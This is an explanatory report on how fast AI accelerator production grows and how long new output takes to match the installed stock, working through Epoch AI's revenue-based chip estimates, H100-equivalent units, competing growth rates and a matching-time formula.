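# How fast AI chip production can grow, and how long it takes to match the chips already installed

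## AI chips, production capacity and the installed stock

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Models need it both in training, when a developer sets a model's internal numbers by running data through it, and in inference, when the finished model answers requests. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing images on screens. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU); Amazon has Trainium, AMD has Instinct and Huawei has Ascend. Nvidia sells its chips in generations, including Hopper (the H100 and H200), which arrived in late 2022, and Blackwell (the B200 and B300), which arrived in late 2024. By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know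 about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many chips, how much power and how much money go into AI.

Making an AI chip takes a chain of companies. The designer sends its plans to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Google goes through Broadcom, which handles the TPU's physical design and places the orders. TSMC prints the processors onto round slices of silicon called wafers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and cuts each wafer into separate processors, or dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor to supply data fast enough. TSMC then joins dies and memory on one base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's main packaging method is CoWoS. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, the large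 cloud companies or Nvidia itself build the packaged chips into servers, typically eight H100s to a server or 72 Blackwell GPUs to a rack. An operator then installs the servers in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest step allows, and Epoch AI judged that this was perhaps memory in late 2025. Huawei's chips come from a separate chain because US export controls restrict the company's access to TSMC.

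### Capacity, production, stock and chips in use

Production capacity is the most that factories could make in a period with their existing plant. Every AI chip needs at least one processor die, several stacks of memory and a place on a packaging line, so the capacity of the chain is the smallest of what each step allows:

chips possible = min(chips that the wafer lines allow, chips that the memory supply allows, chips that the packaging lines allow)

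Production is what factories actually make or sell in a given period, and it can fall short of capacity. If memory were scarce, for example, TSMC could double its packaging lines without shipping any more chips. Other causes include a changeover between chip generations.

The installed stock is every AI chip sold and not yet retired. It changes by simple bookkeeping:

stock at the end = stock at the start + production − retirements

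The stock of AI chips can grow while production stays flat, so the two kinds of growth are easy to confuse. Suppose the world has 10 million chips and its factories make another 10 million every year. The stock doubles in the first year and grows by half in the second. A report that "AI compute doubled" therefore doesn't show whether production grew.

The word "capacity" has several meanings in the published figures. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Their "new capacity" means production, not what factories could make. An earlier Epoch AI data page, from January 2026, gives a growth rate for "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock, but the rate comes from a regression on quarterly sales. Confusing the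 stock with production matters little while growth is steady, because the stock eventually grows at the same rate as production. It matters more after growth speeds up or slows down, because the stock still includes chips from earlier years and its growth rate takes time to adjust.

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI tries to count chips that suppliers have delivered and that are ready for installation. Some of these chips are still waiting for a building or a power connection, so the "installed stock" is slightly larger than the number of chips in use. The difference comes from the deployment lag, the time between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre.

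Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count of the installed stock. It estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts between three and six years, but ignores the losses because production has grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. A rough calculation supports this. If production grows 2.5 times a year, chips from the last two years make up about 84% of all chips ever sold. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, that share would settle at about 56%, and ignoring retirements would begin to make the count misleading.

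Developers stop using a chip to train the largest models well before it stops working. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. After that, the chip can still be used to serve requests. An old chip can therefore count fully toward the installed stock but be nearly useless for a frontier training cluster.

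### H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in strength that adding them up as units gives a poor total. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which weighs each chip against Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

A TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. A chip that stores each number in eight binary digits works faster than one that uses sixteen, but less accurately. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit format because it believes the major laboratories now use it widely for both training and inference. A different precision would seldom change the ranking much, since halving the number of digits roughly doubles the speed of most chips.

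The weights below are Epoch AI's H100e totals divided by its unit counts. The watts are each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Watts per chip | H100e per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 | 0.8 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 | 1.4 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | 400 | 0.4 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
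| B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,400 | 1.8 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 225 | 0.9 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 | 960 | 2.4 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 | 1.3 |

With weights this far apart, the growth rate depends heavily on the unit. Nvidia's sales in the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 are a good case. By Epoch AI's estimates the company sold about 1.07 million data-centre GPUs in the earlier quarter and 1.03 million in the later one, so the count of chips fell slightly. The rated power of those chips went from 0.66 to 1.27 gigawatts, 1.9 times as much. Their computing power went from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100e, 2.9 times as much. Nothing contradictory has happened, because the H100e figure is a product of three factors:

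change in H100e = change in chips × change in watts per chip × change in H100e per watt ≈ 0.97 × 1.98 × 1.49 ≈ 2.9

Blackwell chips are bigger than Hopper chips, draw more power and do more with each watt. Growth in the number of chips therefore understates growth in computing power, and so does growth in total watts, which leaves out the gain in efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the performance of a single chip has risen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, and leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. On those trends, a factory making the same number of chips every year would still add 1.6 times as much computing power each year, and running each year's output would take about 14% more electricity than running the previous year's.

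The number of chips sold is also the measure most affected by product mix. About a quarter of the Nvidia GPUs sold in the third quarter of 2024 were H20s, a heavily weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to satisfy US export rules. By the third quarter of 2025, almost none were. The number of chips sold fell by 3% between those quarters, but it rose by 28% if H20s are excluded from both. Excluding them barely changes the growth in H100e, which goes from 2.9 times to 3.0 times.

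The number of AI chips depends on whether one counts dies or finished packages. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped. Epoch AI interprets this as 3 million packages, because Huang was counting dies and each Blackwell package holds two. TSMC has to make both of these large dies, so demand for wafers can rise even when the number of finished packages stays flat.

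The right unit depends on the question. Dies, memory stacks and packages are useful for judging whether factories can keep up, watts for judging the load on an electricity grid, and H100e is closer to what matters for how much a developer can train or serve. Watts can be ambiguous because a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A one-gigawatt site therefore holds about half a gigawatt of chips, which is some 710,000 H100s or about 420,000 B200s. Those B200s are worth 1.05 million H100e.

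H100e counts only a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed. It ignores memory and the links between chips, though a processor can sit idle while it waits for data from either. In the table, the B200 and the B300 score the same, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory. This omission can matter a lot for inference. Jason Li of Epoch AI built an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, with 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier context already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process per request. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that by this index a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in rack systems, has 8 times the capacity of an H200. Epoch's sales data treat the H200 as equal to an H100, so the ratio in H100e is only about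 2.5. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) found that the capacity of all AI chips sold so far to do this kind of work had grown nearly twice as much over the year as their 8-bit arithmetic.

The index is also a model, and a rather optimistic one. When Epoch checked it against a real system, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Similarly, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that theoretical performance does not necessarily correspond to usefulness for large-scale training. H100e remains the best common unit for adding up different chips, but it probably understates how fast the ability to serve long agentic requests has grown.

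All these totals are estimates, because the companies do not consistently publish exact sales. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures, which are based on reported revenue, and the least in its figures for Amazon's Trainium.

### Growing, rebuilding and moving the stock

The supply of AI hardware limits how much developers can train and serve, and their demand has been growing faster than supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing power used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. The computing power supplied by new chips has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If both rates continued, the largest training runs would have to last longer, use chips more efficiently or take a rising share of the world's stock, and that share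 cannot rise indefinitely. Sales and revenue records show how fast production has grown so far, but judging whether factories can keep increasing output requires evidence about wafers, packaging lines and memory. Forecasts combine both kinds of evidence and are only as good as their assumptions about new production capacity.

How long new production takes to match the chips already installed is a separate question from how fast production can grow. US export controls, for example, restrict sales of new chips but leave most earlier purchases in place, so how much they matter after two years depends on whether the chips made in those two years outweigh all those made before. The time needed to match the existing stock also determines how long an early lead in hardware lasts and how quickly the world could replace chips lost in a disaster that spared the factories.

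Newly made chips match the installed stock much sooner when both are measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) than when chips are counted. About 400,000 B200s match the computing power of a million H100s, and they draw 475 megawatts instead of 700. Replacing old chips in their existing buildings is also easier than adding the same capacity alongside them, which takes more buildings and power. Summing sales records gives the stock and the rate at which chips are added. Observations of data centres can be used to check whether the new chips are running, and manufacturing data help show whether the rate can last.

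Anyone who cannot wait for new chips can try to use existing ones. In principle there is a lot of room to do this, because Epoch AI finds that users other than the top laboratories have much of the world's AI computing power. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that power at the end of 2025, but a cloud company may rent most of its chips to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the computing power that developers use separately from the computing power they own.

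Ownership records and company disclosures can show who holds the chips and roughly how they use them. Only cases in which a company has handed hardware over or switched it to a different job can show how long such a move takes. H100e totals help little with this, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips on one fast network, and the totals don't distinguish a hundred thousand H100e in one hall from the same number spread over fifty buildings.

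## Production growth measured from sales and revenue

AI chip designers rarely report how many chips they sell in a quarter, but Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom must report revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses that revenue and an average price per chip to estimate the number sold. Much of the uncertainty comes from the average price, which the companies don't publish.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a count of chips

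Nvidia's quarterly reports split data-centre revenue into networking (cables and switches) and compute (the GPUs and the hardware around them). Epoch AI starts from compute revenue, which was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year, $102.3 billion the year after that and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. A little of this is software and cloud rental, about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware.

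The next job is to split each quarter's revenue among chip types. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give a good deal away in their commentary on results. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025, for example, and nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter after. The researchers fill the gaps with judgement, and the rest is division:

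chips of one type = compute revenue × hardware share × that type's share of revenue ÷ average price

The B300 in the third quarter of 2025 shows how this works. In the sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026, that quarter's B300s are worth $23.3 billion at $43,000 each:

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 chips × 2.53 H100e per chip ≈ 1.37 million H100e

The $43,000 is an estimate. Analysts put a rack of 72 B200s at between $2.6 million and $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Part of that pays for networking and for components that Nvidia doesn't make, so Epoch AI estimated compute revenue at $33,000 to $42,000 per B200. The B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory, which would raise the price by about $6,000 at $15 a gigabyte and a gross margin of 75%. Adding a premium of 10% to 20% gives a range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300.

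Most of the uncertainty in the chip count comes from the price range. The same $23.3 billion would buy about 612,000 chips at the low price and 475,000 at the high one. The published 90% interval is slightly wider, from 461,000 to 638,000.

Nvidia also sells some of its chips in complete servers, so dividing its revenue by the chip price overstates the number of chips sold. An eight-GPU H100 server is estimated to sell for 38% more than its GPUs would cost separately, and the error would be large if Nvidia sold all its chips this way. However, servers packaged by Nvidia made up only about 20% of its data-centre revenue, according to a 2023 estimate, and other companies assembled most of the rest. Epoch AI allows for server sales by widening its price ranges.

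Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October, so the calendar quarter from July to September overlaps two of them. Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over its days, which smooths out sudden changes. If a new chip's sales jumped in September, they would appear to rise earlier and more gradually.

### Checking the count against Nvidia's own totals

Jensen Huang's totals through October 2025, excluding China, are 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 7% above his Hopper total and 15% below his Blackwell total.

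The Hopper figure is weaker confirmation of the model than it seems, because Epoch AI partly fitted the model to it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a bug, found in January 2026, that had made the Nvidia code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it would have pushed modelled H100 and H200 sales above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which left the total almost unchanged. The revenue figures don't quite match either, since Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while the revenue split in the model implies about $126 billion. Rounding could explain some of that gap, and sales of servers or lesser chips could also contribute.

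Blackwell is the better test of the model, and the model's error is larger there. Epoch AI suspects that its Blackwell prices are a bit too high, or that cheaper variants made up more of the sales than it assumed. Rounding probably doesn't explain the gap, since the head of a listed company would normally round sales down. Nvidia also said that by April 2025 large cloud companies were deploying almost 1,000 of its 72-GPU racks a week. A full quarter at that pace would come to roughly 930,000 GPUs, whereas the model's estimate for Blackwell sales in the second quarter of 2025 is about 650,000.

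Nvidia's disclosed totals come to about 11.6 million H100e, and the modelled totals to 10.7 million, which is 7% or 8% lower. This gap is small next to growth of two or three times a year, but a model that counts too many old chips and too few new ones will slightly understate how fast computing power grew into 2025.

TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026) estimates that the whole market for AI processors and accelerator cards had sales of $58 billion that quarter. The dollar column of Epoch AI's table for the same quarter adds up to a similar $51 billion, though the table leaves out several smaller makers.

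### Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it makes, so Epoch AI uses the accounts of its supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, and its managers have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of such revenue. That implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom accelerators. Meta, the other main customer that year, spent about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same method gives $11 billion to $13 billion for 2025.

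Nobody publishes a price for a TPU. The researchers add up what the processor die, the memory, the packaging and the assembly cost, then allow for Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. Plausible margins range from 50% to 65%, which puts the price between $2,000 and about $2,860 and changes the implied number of chips by about 40%. The median price for the TPU v7 works out to $12,000. One research firm put it at $8,000, and at that price the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

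The mix of TPU versions matters even more for computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its TPU model after experts said Google moves to new versions faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but it raised their computing power by 36% because it attributed more of the spending to stronger chips.

AMD reports data-centre revenue that combines Instinct GPUs with ordinary server processors. The company said Instinct sales passed $5 billion in 2024, and that quarterly sales first passed $1 billion in the middle of that year. Epoch AI interpolates the other quarters of 2024. For the first three quarters of 2025, it estimates that Instinct made up between 25% and 53% of data-centre revenue, depending on the quarter.

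Huawei's figures come from published estimates rather than a revenue model, and those estimates disagree. For 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips, the investment firm Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and suggests that the government figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. The table spreads each year's total evenly, with 150,000 of the main chip in every quarter of 2025, so Huawei's growth between quarters of the same year is zero by construction.

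The Amazon estimate has changed the most. Before Amazon published a total, Epoch AI used satellite images of Project Rainier, the data centres Amazon has built for the AI developer Anthropic, and guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those data centres held. This gave an estimate of 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. It still takes the timing of those deliveries from analysts' charts, and its estimate leaves out the newer Trainium3.

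| Designer | Starting evidence | Weakest step | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported compute revenue, checked against company totals | Average prices | Highest |
| Google | Broadcom's AI chip revenue | Mix of TPU versions, Broadcom's margin | Medium |
| AMD | One annual Instinct figure, combined data-centre revenue | Instinct's share in each quarter | Medium to low |
| Huawei | Published analyst estimates | Analysts differ by a factor of four | Low |
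| Amazon | One company total for Trainium2 | Timing, older and newer models | Lowest in Epoch AI's own ranking |

Epoch AI states only the top and the bottom of this ranking. The order in between depends on how many guesses separate each figure from a reported number. Amazon's place at the bottom looks out of date because Epoch AI's reasons for it apply to the older, indirect estimate. Amazon's Trainium2 total now has better support than any figure for Huawei. Epoch AI has also added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose annual report gives unit sales. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main chip in 2025, up from 25,000, but each has only about a quarter of an H100's computing power.

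The weak estimates have a limited effect on the total because Nvidia made more than 60% of the computing power sold. Huawei accounted for about 3% of it in the third quarter of 2025, so halving Huawei's figure would lower the total by less than 2%.

### Why the growth estimates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing power, which differ in what they measure or which years they cover. A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* per year doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g* months.

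| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock, Nvidia only | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3× (90% interval 2.2 to 2.5) | 10 months |
| Quarterly sales, all makers covered | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3× (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) | 7 months |
| Quarterly sales, 2023 surge | 2023 | about 6× | under 5 months |
| Quarterly sales, latest estimate | 2024 to mid-2026 | about 2.5× | 9 months |

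The growth rate of 2.3 comes from an older method that Epoch AI used to estimate the stock of Nvidia chips. Its researchers took a database of known AI data centres and valued the GPUs in each. These sites accounted for only about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, so the researchers assumed that the missing ones held the same mix of chips and scaled up. They allowed three months between sale and first use, and removed chips as they failed, assuming an average life of five years. They measured 16-bit speed, while the newer work uses 8-bit. Changing the average life to three or nine years left the growth rate at 2.3.

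The stock in this series grew by a factor of about 2.5 in each of the years 2020, 2021 and 2022, by only 1.7 in 2023, and by 2.7 in 2024. Growth was slowest in 2023 even though H100 sales took off that year. This is probably in part because the series enters 2023 with a large stock, so the new H100s added proportionally less. The series adds about half a million H100e of A100-generation chips during 2022, more than twice as much as the sales model does. The older method assumes that a chip's price falls by 30% a year after launch, so the same revenue implies more chips. The series also ends before Blackwell chips appear in its data. The growth factor of 2.3 is therefore a fair long-run average for the stock, but a poor guide to how fast production is growing now.

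The 3.3 is a rate for production. Epoch AI took the H100e sold in each quarter since the start of 2022 and fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which amounts to assuming a single constant growth rate throughout. That assumption is the trouble, because 2023 was unlike the years after it. Nvidia's sales in the table show this:

fourth quarter of 2022 to fourth quarter of 2023: 450,000 ÷ 77,000 ≈ 5.8 times in one year

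fourth quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2025: (2,373,000 ÷ 450,000)^(1/1.75) ≈ 2.6 times a year

whole period: (2,373,000 ÷ 77,000)^(1/2.75) ≈ 3.5 times a year

The fitted growth rate of 3.5 averages a surge and a slower climb, and Nvidia's sales did not grow at close to that rate in either period. The line is fitted to sales from 2022 to 2025, and most of its slope comes from four quarters. Extending it past 2025 would mean assuming that something like 2023 will keep recurring. The fitted rate will also fall as later quarters are added, even if production keeps growing as it has since 2024.

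A smaller problem with the same line is that sales of AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips enter the table only in the first quarter of 2024, although all three companies had sold AI chips before. This makes growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at that point. In its own table, though, they made up about a quarter of the computing power sold in that quarter, and roughly a fifth after the later cut to Trainium2. The published rate doesn't seem to depend on this jump. The same kind of fit on Nvidia's complete quarters alone, which have no such jump, also gives about 3.3 times a year, against 3.9 for all makers together.

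Juniewicz and You estimated in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's summary, that quarterly additions of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5 times a year from 2024 on. Comparing calendar years gives a figure close to 2.5, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added in 2025 was 2.7 times what was added in 2024.

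Growth appears to have kept slowing since 2024 in some of the data, but Epoch AI reports that this further slowing is not statistically significant. Quarterly sales vary enough to produce such a pattern by chance even if the underlying growth rate were constant. For example, if Nvidia's H100e sales grew at a steady 2.5 times a year, they would rise by 26% every quarter. In the four quarters to September 2025, they rose by 49%, 37%, 12% and 25%. A few weak quarters are therefore little evidence of a slower trend, particularly if a new generation of chips is about to arrive, but the data don't rule out a real slowdown.

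### The newest quarters, and whether growth comes from more chips or stronger ones

The balance between selling more chips and selling more powerful ones has varied widely from year to year. The figures below compare each third quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Designer | Period | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2022 to 2023 | 1.8× | 2.6× | 4.6× |
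| Nvidia | 2023 to 2024 | 2.7× | 0.9× | 2.4× |
| Nvidia | 2024 to 2025 | 1.0× | 2.9× | 2.9× |
| Google TPU | 2023 to 2024 | 2.1× | 1.7× | 3.6× |
| Google TPU | 2024 to 2025 | 1.4× | 3.1× | 4.4× |
| Google TPU | 2025 to 2026 | 1.0× | 2.5× | 2.5× |

Between 2023 and 2024, Nvidia mostly sold one generation of chips and sold many more of them, while the weaker H20 slightly lowered average performance per chip. The following year's gain in performance per chip came entirely from the switch to Blackwell. Performance per chip tends to jump when a new generation arrives and then stay about level until the next.

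Blackwell already made up 86% of the GPUs that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025, and the B300 has the same 8-bit rating as the B200 that it replaced. Finishing the switch from Hopper could therefore raise the average chip's 8-bit rating by only about 10%. Growth in Nvidia's output beyond that had to come from selling more Blackwells until Rubin, the next generation, went on sale. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recently begun to ship Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. The growth rate of 2.5 times a year therefore includes no gain from Rubin, and this lull between generations could make growth look slower than it is.

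Google's TPUs were going through a changeover at the same time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, up about 65% from the previous quarter, and their total computing power at 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's. The average chip therefore became about 1.2 times as powerful, reaching 2.5 H100e, slightly above the 2.33 of a TPU v7. Rounding could explain the difference, as could the first deliveries of the next version, the TPU 8i, which had entered production shipments according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

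Doubling in one quarter is a sixteenfold annual pace, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate it. Before the surge in the middle of 2026, Google had been between generations and TPU sales had evidently dipped. Epoch AI estimates that about 780,000 TPUs, worth 0.8 million H100e, were sold in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, the number sold in a quarter had barely changed, but their computing power had grown 2.5 times, almost exactly matching the worldwide trend.

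Broadcom's accounts are consistent with this. The investor site TIKR reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the company's fiscal third quarter of 2026, which ended around the start of August. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, puts the figure for the same quarter a year earlier at $5.2 billion. Custom accelerators made up 73% of the third-quarter 2026 revenue, about $12.2 billion, and had grown more than 3.5-fold in a year. The bank HSBC had forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026. At that share, 800,000 TPUs would have cost about $11,900 each, very close to Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000 for the v7. The two figures share some inputs, so their agreement shows little more than that the estimates are consistent with one another. Broadcom expected AI chip revenue to rise to $21.7 billion in the following quarter, according to Constellation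 Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

Google's spending on custom chips thus grew faster than the computing power it bought. At the median prices in Epoch AI's model, a TPU v6e cost Google about $4,400 per H100e and the much larger v7 about $5,150, though the v7 is also built for training and carries more memory. By contrast, Nvidia's compute revenue per H100e sold fell from roughly $35,000 in 2023 to $31,000 in 2024 and a little under $19,000 in the first nine months of 2025. Revenue growth alone would have badly understated the growth in Nvidia's output in 2025, and overstated it for TPUs in 2026.

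Broadcom's revenue is also becoming a less reliable measure of TPU production. In 2024 its large custom accelerator customers were Google and Meta, and Meta's spending was public. By 2026 Broadcom was also selling TPUs to Anthropic and had begun to ship OpenAI's own chip. With each new customer, analysts must estimate another share of Broadcom's revenue before they can convert the revenue into a number of TPUs.

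### Growth in capacity to serve AI agents

All of these rates are in H100e, which Epoch AI considers most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Running a finished model depends more on memory. To generate each token, the chips have to read the model's weights and the data saved from earlier in the conversation. That data takes up memory until the request is finished, and a chip that runs out of memory can't take on another request, however fast its arithmetic is. When a large model is split across chips, they also have to keep passing intermediate results to one another.

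Li's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, accounts for both memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. He based his comparison on the long requests typical of AI agents, programs in which a model takes many steps on its own and carries a growing record of what it has done. SemiAnalysis' own benchmark uses a similar workload, which *About InferenceX* describes as long-context coding work over many turns.

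Li found that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, and Epoch AI reports that computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year, so capacity per H100e rose by about 77%. At those rates, agentic capacity doubles in a little over five months and computing power in almost nine.

The mix of chips can produce a gap like this without any change in how many the factories make. Suppose the world's stock consisted of one million H200s, and the year's production was 640,000 GB300s. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H200s in H100e but as 8 in Li's index:

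growth in H100e = 1 + 0.64 × 2.5 = 2.6 times

growth in agentic capacity = 1 + 0.64 × 8 ≈ 6.1 times

The measured 4.6 is lower than 6.1, as expected, because the real stock already contained many Blackwell chips at the start of the year. Once the weaker chips are a small part of the total, further sales of the same generation will raise both measures at about the same rate. The extra growth in serving capacity therefore comes from changing generations, and it will last only if Rubin and later chips improve memory and links faster than arithmetic.

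The reliability of the 4.6 figure depends on whether the index overestimates other chips by the same factor of two as the GB300. If it does, the level is wrong but the growth rate is right. If it overestimates the newest rack systems more than older servers, the growth rate is too high as well. One comparison on one chip isn't enough to tell which is true. Measurements that run real software on many kinds of chip, such as SemiAnalysis's, are the natural way to find out, although the software changes so quickly that results soon go out of date.

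Even a growth rate of 4.6 may not keep up with use. In an earlier estimate of inference capacity, summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. They made the estimate months before Li's index existed, so a measure that gives more credit to memory could narrow the gap.

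## How long new production takes to equal the stock

The matching time depends on three numbers: the installed stock S, the amount F that factories make per year at the start, and the rate g at which that production grows. If production stays flat, the answer is a division:

matching time = S ÷ F

With 10 million chips installed and 5 million more coming each year, it takes two years.

If production grows, later months add more than earlier ones. Suppose growth is continuous, so that after t years factories are producing F × e^(gt) chips a year. Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so production that multiplies by 2.5 each year has g = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. Adding up everything that factories make between now and time t gives

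new chips by time t = F × (e^(gt) − 1) ÷ g

and setting that equal to S and solving for t gives

matching time = ln(1 + g × S ÷ F) ÷ g

In the example above, growth of 2.5 times a year cuts the matching time from 24 months to about 14. As g approaches zero, the expression approaches S ÷ F, the matching time for flat production.

The matching time is often close to the doubling time, and the two are equal if production has always grown at the rate g. All past production then adds up to a stock S of F ÷ g, so g × S ÷ F equals 1 and the formula reduces to ln 2 ÷ g, which is the doubling time. If production grows 2.5-fold a year, both are 9.1 months.

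The matching time and the doubling time differ once the growth rate changes. After a surge, the stock is smaller than F ÷ g because it hasn't caught up with the new pace, so matching it takes less than the doubling time. After a slowdown, it takes longer. If production had always grown 2.5-fold a year and then suddenly stopped growing, the matching time would be 1 ÷ g, or 13 months, which is only four months longer than if growth had continued.

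### Working it on the January 2026 table

The last complete quarter in Epoch AI's January 2026 table of quarterly chip sales is the third quarter of 2025. Estimated sales through that quarter total 16.54 million H100e. Sales in the third quarter alone were 3.89 million, an annual rate of 15.6 million.

| Production after September 2025 | Matching time | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
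| Flat | 12.7 months | none |
| Grows 2.5× a year | 8.9 months | 9.1 months |
| Grows 3.3× a year | 8.2 months | 7.0 months |

If production grows 3.3-fold a year, new production takes longer to match the installed stock than production takes to double. This is because the real stock was larger than the 13 million H100e that steady past growth at that rate would have produced. At 2.5-fold a year, the implied stock is 17 million H100e, close to the real one, so the matching and doubling times are nearly equal.

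Adding up production quarter by quarter gives 8.1 months, a little less than the formula. If production grows 2.5 times a year, it rises 26% a quarter, so the next three quarters would bring 4.9, 6.2 and 7.7 million H100e. The first two total 11 million, and the remaining 5.5 million needed to equal the stock take about 70% of the third. The formula gives a longer time because F is an average over July to September. By the end of September, factories on that growth path would already have been producing about 12% more than that average.

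These figures can now be checked against actual growth. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the combined computing power of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. In the January table, the stock grew by a factor of 1.31 in the first three months of that period, so it grew by a factor of 2.6 ÷ 1.31, or almost exactly two, in the other nine. Rounding in the 2.6 could put the result anywhere between 1.95 and 2.03. New production therefore took about nine months to match the stock of September 2025. The more careful quarterly sum gave 8.1 months, which suggests that production grew somewhat more slowly than 2.5 times a year over those quarters.

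A year earlier, the formula instead overestimated the time. The stock at the end of September 2024 was 5.0 million H100e, and production that quarter was 1.36 million. With 2.5-fold growth, the formula gives 8.0 months, but according to the later entries in the table, factories needed only 6.4. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips in that period, and output in H100e rose by 40% in each of the next two quarters. Assuming a constant growth rate tends to overestimate the time just before a new generation of chips and underestimate it when one is overdue.

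### The newest quarters

Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales by company, lists fourth-quarter 2025 sales of 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The total is about 4.5 million.

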